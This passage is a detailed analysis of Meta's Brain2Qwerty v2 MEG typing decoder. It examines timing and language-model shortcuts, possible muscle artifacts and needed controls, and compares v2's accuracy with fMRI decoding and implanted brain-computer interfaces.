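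In practice, rhythm helped v1 very little. When Jayalath and Parker Jones repeated their test on v1, character accuracy fell from 34.9 to 6.8 percent, as mentioned earlier. Chance was 3.45 percent, or one in 29, because v1 distinguishes 29 kinds of key. The synthetic signals therefore reached only about a tenth of the real recordings' advantage over chance:

(6.8 − 3.45) / (34.9 − 3.45) = 0.11

The 34.9 percent is lower than the roughly 70 percent of characters the system gets right, partly because this test uses balanced accuracy, which gives every key equal weight. The letters "z", "k" and "w", which v1 couldn't decode, therefore count as much as common ones. With ordinary accuracy, a program that always guessed the most frequent character would be right 14 percent of the time.

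v2 avoids this form of the problem altogether, because its continuous recording contains no shifted copies to compare.

### Sentence length and repeated sentences

Even in a continuous recording, the length can be a clue to the text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation*. They took EEG and MEG recordings of people listening to speech and replaced them with random noise that kept the original timing.

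Their first test confirmed the problem with word length. The correct word was among the decoder's ten best guesses 63.2 percent of the time when it was given noise and 63.7 percent when it was given brain recordings. The number of words in a sentence was another clue, partly because one-word sentences are often "yes" or "okay". Accuracy was 28.2 percent after the researchers blurred the word timings, and it fell to 15.2 percent when they also regrouped the brain data into fixed runs of 50 words.

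In the test most relevant to v2, networks decoded whole sentences as sequences of phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. They were trained with CTC, the same method used for v2's encoder. When the networks could determine the position of the last time step, and therefore the length of the sentence, the phoneme error rate was 24.4 percent with noise as input and 36.2 percent with brain recordings. The error rate may have been lower with noise because noise contained nothing that interfered with the network's use of the length.

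This worked only because the test sentences also occurred in training. The researchers tested the decoder on new people, but everyone had listened to the same material, so the decoder could learn how long the recording for each sentence was and identify the sentence from that length. On sentences missing from the training data, it did poorly with both noise and brain recordings.

A rough calculation shows why repetition matters. Suppose a recording's length rules out all but one in 32 of the sentences in a collection. That would leave four of v1's 128 sentences, but about 690 of 22,000 different sentences. Length is almost useless for identifying a new sentence, because about 2³³, or 8.6 billion, plausible sentences are as long as the 33-character "cars are not allowed on this road". This estimate assumes that English text contains roughly one bit of information per character.

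Zhang, Li and colleagues didn't test typing, and their result probably applies to it only weakly. An audio clip lasts equally long for every listener, but the time needed to type a sentence varies between people and between attempts. That makes it hard to recognise a sentence by how long it took to type, even if the training data includes someone else typing it.

v2 could still estimate the approximate number of characters from a recording's length, particularly if each recording ends at the last key press. How much this helps depends partly on how the network represents time. The large advantage for noise appeared with absolute positions, which number the time steps from the start. Relative positions describe only how far apart two steps are. v2's training code is public, so other researchers can check which kind it uses and where its recordings end.

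Repeated sentences are a risk even without length clues, so Lévy and colleagues kept similar sentences in the same set when they divided the v1 data. They scored each pair of sentences from 0 to 1 by the words they shared, giving rare words more weight, and kept pairs that scored above 0.5 together. Meta's *Typing decoding*, the documentation for a benchmark task that uses the EEG recordings, describes a similar rule.

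The rule is based on shared words, not shared grammar, so v1's recurring sentence pattern could still appear in both the training and test sentences. v2's sentences are more varied, which should reduce any advantage the decoder gets from this repetition. However, the 22,000 sentences reported in the v2 abstract are the total typed, which may include the same sentence typed by different people.

### What a language model can guess

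A decoder that includes a language model can also score well without brain data. *The Capacity of Thought* (2026) describes a decoder that combined functional MRI with Meta's language model Llama 3.2. During training, the model largely bypassed the noisy brain signals and improved by predicting text instead. The paper concludes that studies of this kind need strict controls in which the decoder receives no usable brain data.

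Jayalath and Parker Jones ran a set of such controls on their own decoder for heard words. They tested it on 100 short sentences that a hospital patient might say, built from a vocabulary of 92 words. The decoder combined five recordings of each word, and Qwen3-8B, a larger relative of v2's language model, helped choose the sentence. Qwen3 received the number of words and a prompt describing a patient's request to hospital staff.

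| Input | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 73.8 percent |
| Brain recordings alone | 74.3 percent |
| Noise and language model | 97.1 percent |
| Shuffled brain signals and language model | 88.3 percent |
| Brain recordings and language model | 36.6 percent |

The language model alone got about a quarter of the words right by predicting typical requests, which is the baseline a brain decoder has to beat. On a second set of 100 sentences, whose more varied content was much harder to predict, the language model's error rate rose to 91.8 percent.

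For the noise control, the researchers replaced the recordings with random numbers that had the same average and variance as real MEG at each sensor and moment. This was worse than no brain input, because the random evidence steered the language model away from likely sentences. For the shuffled control, they assigned the network's real outputs to the wrong words. This preserved all the general properties of brain data and removed only the connection to the correct text. The error rate rose from 36.6 to 88.3 percent, so the decoder's accuracy depended on having the right recording for each word.

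In these noise and shuffled tests, the decoder had been trained on real MEG and only the test input changed. These tests can't rule out every shortcut, because a network that relied on timing might fail on noise simply because the noise differed from its training data. The synthetic-signal test is stricter because the researchers retrained the network on the artificial data, so it could learn from any clues that remained.

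### What is known about v2

Neither the abstract by Zhang and colleagues nor Meta's announcement mentions a control for v2 that used noise, shuffled recordings or the language model alone. The news site The Decoder describes comparisons with the encoder alone and with the n-gram model, but both use real recordings.

The encoder gets 45 percent of words right without a separate language model, which is still strong evidence that the text comes from brain activity. In the hospital test, Qwen3 alone got only about 8 percent right on the more varied sentences, even though it was choosing from 92 words and was given each sentence's word count. Guessing v2's sentences from an open vocabulary should be harder still. Most of the encoder's correct words must therefore depend on information in the recordings, unless many test sentences also occurred in training. The encoder can learn common words and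 spellings from its training sentences, but it needs the recording to determine which of them the person typed.

The contribution of v2's language model is harder to judge. The ten-point gain from the word embeddings suggests that the full system uses the additional brain data, but a shuffled test would measure this more directly. Researchers could give the language model the right characters with word embeddings from another sentence, and then the right word embeddings with characters from another sentence.

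v2 does seem to avoid one well-known mistake. Some earlier decoders received the correct preceding words during testing, a practice called teacher forcing, and Zhang, Li and colleagues cite research in which such tests gave high scores even with noise. According to Madishetty, v2's language model builds each sentence on its own previous output. The sentence about the stairs fits this description. A model that had just been given "cars are not" would hardly have continued with "fallen down the stairs".

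Controls would be most informative if the researchers reported them for each participant. Maghsoudi, Kankanala and colleagues (2026) found in *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* that a language model helped more with imagined speech than with heard speech, which produces a stronger brain signal. Jayalath and Parker Jones likewise had to give the language model three times as much weight when they used one recording per word as when they used five. An average over v2's nine participants could therefore hide that one person's text comes largely from the language model.

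For each person, researchers could swap recordings between sentences of similar length and decode them again. If the error rate hardly changed, the recordings had contributed little to the decoded text. The same test would provide a baseline for v2's semantic error rate. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) warns that embedding-based scores can make decoders look better than they are, and two unrelated English sentences may score as somewhat similar. Until the v2 recordings are released, other laboratories could run these tests only on the v1 data.

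### Muscle and hand movement

None of these controls can separate brain signals from traces of movement. Replacing the recording with noise removes both, and shuffling pairs both with the wrong sentence. A decoder that relied on finger movements picked up by the sensors could therefore pass every test.

*Emg2qwerty* (Sivakumar et al.) recorded the electrical activity of the muscles that move the fingers in 108 people and predicted key presses from it alone. Whether such muscle signals affect Brain2Qwerty depends on how much of them reaches the MEG sensors.

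In the v1 study, the keyboard was 70 centimetres from the sensors. If a magnetic field weakens with the square of the distance, a source that far away produces

(5/70)² = 0.005

times the field of an equally strong source 5 centimetres away. A muscle in the hand would have to be about 200 times as strong as the activity in the motor cortex to have the same effect. Two-thirds of the sensors also measured differences in the field over a short distance, which largely cancels distant sources. v1's developers then removed everything above 20 cycles a second, where most of the electrical activity of muscles lies.

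Slower movements are harder to rule out. Typing nearly seven keys a second could shake the shoulders or head at the same rate, which is within the frequency range that v1 kept. Neck and shoulder muscles are much closer to the sensors than the hands. A slight head tilt that differed between left-hand and right-hand keys would help a decoder narrow down the key, though not identify it exactly.

The distribution of the signal across the head is better evidence of brain activity than the pattern of v1's mistakes. Lévy and colleagues found that the difference between left-hand and right-hand key presses had the pattern typical of activity in the motor cortex, and The Decoder reports that v2's signal comes mainly from there too. The mistakes are weaker evidence because a decoder of the motor cortex would confuse neighbouring keys, but so could a decoder of muscle signals, since neighbouring keys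 involve similar muscles.

Timing also suggests that the text comes from brain activity. In the companion study of the v1 recordings, a letter was detectable almost half a second before its key press, when the volunteer was still typing the letter about three positions before it. Some of this early signal could come from the movements used to type previous letters, because those letters make some next letters more likely than others. The first letter of a sentence would be a cleaner test, since no typing comes before it.

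For a direct test, researchers could record arm and neck muscle activity and head position along with the MEG. They could then remove everything in the MEG that these measurements predict, retrain the decoder and see how much accuracy is left. The accounts of v2 by Meta and The Decoder don't mention such a test.

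## Comparison with other non-invasive systems and with implants

Meta's announcement contrasts v2's 61 percent word accuracy with "the 8% word accuracy from other non-invasive methods". This comparison exaggerates v2's advance, because the 8 percent almost certainly comes from a very different task. The announcement also says v2 approaches accuracy that previously required brain surgery, which is fair only for v2's best participant and only against older implants.

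### The source of the 8 percent

Meta doesn't name the methods behind the figure. The Decoder compares v2 with an earlier functional MRI study that had a word error rate of 92 to 94 percent, or a word accuracy of 6 to 8 percent. Matuschak gives the same error rates in notes on *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, a 2022 preprint by Tang, LeBel, Jain and Huth. If that preprint is Meta's source, the "other non-invasive methods" are a single study, and 8 percent is its best score.

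Tang and colleagues used functional MRI to scan people listening to stories, and tried to reconstruct what they heard. Functional MRI is too slow to separate words, because a burst of brain activity changes blood flow for about ten seconds, during which a storyteller speaks 20 or more words. The decoder therefore used a language model to write text whose meaning fitted the scans. In two further tests described in NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, the researchers could identify which of five short stories a volunteer was imagining, and the decoder produced general descriptions of silent films that volunteers watched.

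Matuschak calls the word error rate misleading for this decoder because the decoder aims for the gist. Suppose the story contains "the boy fell off his bike" and the output is "a child had an accident while cycling". The meaning is similar, but no word matches and there is one extra word, so the word error rate is 7/6, or 117 percent. By contrast, the researchers trained v2 to reproduce, word for word, the specific sentences that volunteers typed.

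Tang and colleagues used 16 hours of training recordings per person, more than v2's ten, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the low score. The task and the scanner probably matter more. Yang and colleagues cite a study that decoded heard speech, also using MEG and ten hours of recordings per participant. It got 65.8 percent of characters wrong, about twice v2's 31 percent. The decoders differ too, but the result suggests that typed letters, each with its own finger movement, are easier to recover than heard ones.

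v1 is a better baseline, because its volunteers also typed. Its best participant reached 48 percent word accuracy, according to Tom's Hardware. Even the more pessimistic of the earlier estimates for v1's average, about 15 percent, is nearly twice Meta's 8 percent.

### Heard speech with a 36.6 percent error rate

In September 2026, Jayalath and Parker Jones reported a word error rate of 36.6 percent for heard speech in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*. That is slightly lower than v2's average, and their decoder avoids the timing shortcut that inflated earlier results. But their test was easier than v2's in several ways.

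The decoder combined five recordings of each word. If the noise is independent across recordings, averaging five reduces it to 1/√5, or about 45 percent, of its original level. To supply those recordings, a user would need 35 attempts for a seven-word message, whereas v2's volunteers typed each sentence once. The next table gives word error rates, in percent, for the two sets of 100 test sentences.

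| | Short hospital requests | More varied sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 73.8 | 91.8 |
| With one recording per word | 65.6 | 76.3 |
| With five recordings per word | 36.6 | 44.8 |

For the hospital requests, with one recording per word, the brain data improved on the language model's guesses by only about eight points. The 76.3 percent error rate for varied sentences and single recordings comes from the conditions closest to v2's, and is almost twice v2's average.

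The decoder also chose from just 92 words, which included every correct word, whereas v2 has to find the right word among all the words of English. The subject matter helped too, since the error rate rose from 36.6 to 55.2 percent when the researchers replaced the prompt about hospital requests with a generic one.

Jayalath and Parker Jones gave the decoder the start time of every word, and therefore the number of words. It couldn't omit or add words, so all its errors were substitutions. Brain2Qwerty v2 has to infer where words begin and end, so its 39 percent error rate also includes omitted and added words.

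All the recordings came from one person, who had listened to about 80 hours of speech in the scanner. The 36.6 percent is therefore an average over repeated training of the same decoder on one person's data, and it doesn't measure how results differ between people. The researchers assembled the test sentences from separate recordings of single words, so the listener never heard them as sentences.

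The task was harder than v2's in one respect, because the listener made no deliberate movements and so gave the decoder no strong motor signal to work with. Jayalath and Parker Jones studied hearing as a step towards decoding imagined speech, and they don't present the decoder as a working communication device. v2 is much more accurate under less favourable conditions, but it was tested on typing, so its accuracy doesn't show that its design would decode speech better.

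*The 2026 PNPL Competition* uses a measure intended for comparisons between decoders with different vocabularies, called open-vocabulary mutual information:

OVMI = C × I

C is the share of everyday language that the decoder's vocabulary covers, and I is the number of bits of information the output carries about each intended word in that vocabulary. If the vocabulary covers 40 percent of everyday words and the decoder conveys 3 bits about each of them, the score is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 bits per word. A small vocabulary makes high accuracy easier to reach but lowers C. Neither Meta's announcement nor the v2 abstract gives this score, so v2 can't yet be compared with the heard-speech decoder in this way.

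### Typing with an implant

*Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, March 2026) is the implant study most similar to v2. It describes two people with paralysis who typed by attempting to move their fingers. According to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis*, the participant looks at a picture of a QWERTY keyboard on which each key corresponds to one of the ten fingers and one of three movements (up, down or curled), which gives 30 combinations. The participant attempts the movement for each letter, but the hand stays still.

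Each participant had 384 electrodes in the motor cortex, arranged in six small grids of 64, according to the dataset released with the paper. These electrodes pick up the electrical spikes of nerve cells close to their tips. An MEG sensor several centimetres away detects only the combined field of many thousands of cells, so its signal contains far less detail for distinguishing one finger from the next.

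The faster participant, a 48-year-old man with a spinal cord injury, reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute with a word error rate of 1.6 percent. The other participant is a 33-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He breathes with a ventilator and can move only his eyes, according to ScienceBlog's *The Brain That Learned to Type Again*. He typed up to 47 characters, or about nine words, a minute, as Nature Asia's *Neuroscience* (2026) reports. Neither that press release nor the paper's abstract gives his word error rate, so the 1.6 percent is one person's result, as is v2's 22 percent.

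At the implant's word error rate of 1.6 percent, about one in nine seven-word sentences contains an error, while v2 averages 1.5 errors per sentence even for its best participant. The implant achieved this rate with a 5-gram model, a simple statistical corrector of the kind v1 used, which supports the conclusion that signal quality matters more than the language model.

The implant users' slower typing explains at most part of the difference. At 110 characters a minute, the implant's decoder had about 0.55 seconds per letter, compared with about 0.15 seconds in the v1 study. But *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that the faster implant user started at 30 to 40 characters a minute and that his accuracy remained stable as he sped up.

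The implant also needed much less training data. Jude and colleagues report accurate decoding with as few as 30 calibration sentences, while v2's volunteers typed about 2,400 each. But the calibration doesn't last. ScienceBlog reports that the faster participant's decoder stayed usable for about seven days, and a member of the team told Scientific American that "you have to tune it each day" (*Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*).

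### Which implant results v2 matches

Implants that decode attempted speech have improved quickly, so whether Meta's claim holds depends on which implant v2 is compared with. The table below lists word error rates in percent.

| System | Task | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| v2, average of nine people | Typing | 39 |
| v2, best participant | Typing | 22 |
| Speech implant, 2021 | Attempted speech | 25.6 (median) |
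| Later speech implant, 78 words a minute | Attempted speech | 25 (median) |
| Speech implant, 2024 | Attempted speech | 2.5 |
| Typing implant, 2026 | Attempted finger movements | 1.6 |
| Speech implant used at home, 2026 | Attempted speech | Under 1 |

v2's average error rate of 39 percent is worse than that of any of these implants. The best participant's 22 percent is slightly better than the 2021 result, which Jayalath and Parker Jones describe as a landmark, and better than the figure Scientific American reports for the same group's later implant. v2's best result is more impressive because the 2021 system had a vocabulary of only 50 words. But v2's volunteer was a healthy person with working hands, while the 2021 implant's user was a paralysed man trying to speak.

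It is wrong to say that v2 is "approaching" current implants. Its error rate is about 24 times the typing implant's on average, and about 14 times for its best participant. Zhang and colleagues are more careful in their abstract, where they write that non-invasive methods "are still lagging behind" and that v2 "starts to operate" at a level once thought exclusive to implants. The second claim is defensible for the best participant because it refers to past expectations rather than to current implants.

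Laboratory error rates also don't measure how much people can use a system in daily life. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) describes a man with ALS who used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. In formal tests with a 125,000-word vocabulary, the implant got more than 99 percent of words right. In everyday use, he rated 92 percent of the sentences as at least mostly correct. This may be the source of the "92 per cent sentence-level accuracy" that The Next Web mentions for surgical work. If so, that figure includes sentences with some errors and isn't comparable with the 28 percent of sentences that v2 decoded perfectly for its best participant.

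Implants have serious disadvantages that these numbers don't reflect. They require brain surgery, and each study has involved only one or two people. As of March 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration hadn't approved any implant of this kind for people with paralysis, according to Scientific American. A non-invasive system could be useful even with a higher error rate, particularly for people who can't have surgery or don't want it.

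### Whether v2 works in real time

v2 did not work in real time in the published study, although Meta describes it as capable of doing so. Besides The Decoder, which lists this among the missing features, The Next Web reports that the models produce nothing until typing has finished. The Next Web also gives v2 some of v1's limitations, so it is weak evidence by itself, but on this point the two articles agree. The abstract by Zhang and colleagues uses "real-time" only for the MEG recordings. A scanner can record brain activity as it happens even if a computer decodes it weeks later.

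Meta may mean that v2 could return a sentence soon after the person finishes typing it. This is plausible because the system no longer needs key-press times, and a four-billion-parameter language model can generate seven words in about a second or less on a modern graphics processor. Showing each letter as the person types it would be harder, because the language model works on the character string for the whole sentence.

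The typing implant decodes text live. Its network predicts a letter every 20 milliseconds and highlights the most likely one on the screen, while the 5-gram model keeps updating the text. When the participant types freely, the decoder ends the sentence automatically after a run of blank predictions. Brain2Qwerty v2 instead receives signals from a typing phase that the experiment has already marked out. For everyday use, it would have to decode text live and recognise when someone starts and stops typing.

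Live output could improve results as well as convenience. The faster implant user roughly tripled his speed with practice, while his decoder's design stayed the same. v2's volunteers could not adapt in this way, so their scores may underestimate what people could achieve with feedback. The scores could also overestimate it if seeing a wrong word makes users hesitate or tense up.

### People who cannot move their fingers

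The Oxford-led organisers of the PNPL competition call the Brain2Qwerty results interesting but currently see no clear way to extend typing-based decoding to patients who can't move their fingers. They don't explain this objection further.

Both participants in the implant study had lost the use of their hands, and one could move only his eyes, yet their motor cortex still produced distinct signals for different fingers. Typing can therefore be a way for some people with almost complete paralysis to communicate. It can't help everyone, because some people can't produce even the brain activity for an attempted finger movement, according to ScienceBlog.

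No one yet knows whether MEG can detect those signals from outside the head. None of the published v2 results separates the brain's commands to the fingers from its response to the sensations of typing. If v2 relies heavily on that response, accuracy could fall sharply for someone who tries to type but can't move their fingers.

Collecting training data from paralysed patients should at least be possible, because v2 needs only recordings paired with sentences, not key-press times. Jude and colleagues obtained the same kind of data by showing their participants a sentence and asking them to attempt to type it. Researchers could do the same with MEG.

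Ten hours of recording would be a heavy burden for many patients, though. The PNPL organisers consider about ten minutes of data from a new user clinically feasible, and each v2 volunteer provided sixty times that. Training on other people's recordings might make up for some of the difference, but neither Zhang and colleagues' abstract nor Meta's announcement includes a test on anyone outside the training group.

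According to The Next Web, Meta thinks the system might help people with limited mobility but probably wouldn't help fully locked-in patients unless researchers rebuilt the task around imagined movement. For clinical use, the team plans to switch to portable MEG sensors that work at room temperature, The Decoder reports.

These sensors, called optically pumped magnetometers, measure magnetic fields by shining a laser through a gas of atoms. They can sit directly on the scalp. If that reduced the distance to the motor cortex from 5 to 3 centimetres, the signal would be about 2.8 times as strong ((5/3)²). However, each sensor tends to be noisier than a conventional one. v2 lost little accuracy with half its sensors, which suggests that a wearable helmet could work with fewer sensors.

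Wittevrongel, Holmes and colleagues (2021) have already used such sensors in a real-time speller, described in *Practical real-time MEG-based neural interfacing with optically pumped magnetometers*, though the task was different from typing on a keyboard. Wearable sensors would make the scanner easier to use and might strengthen the signal, but they wouldn't resolve the Oxford objection. That would take a trial in which people who can't move their fingers attempt to type during MEG recording, and neither the v2 abstract nor Meta's announcement mentions plans for one.
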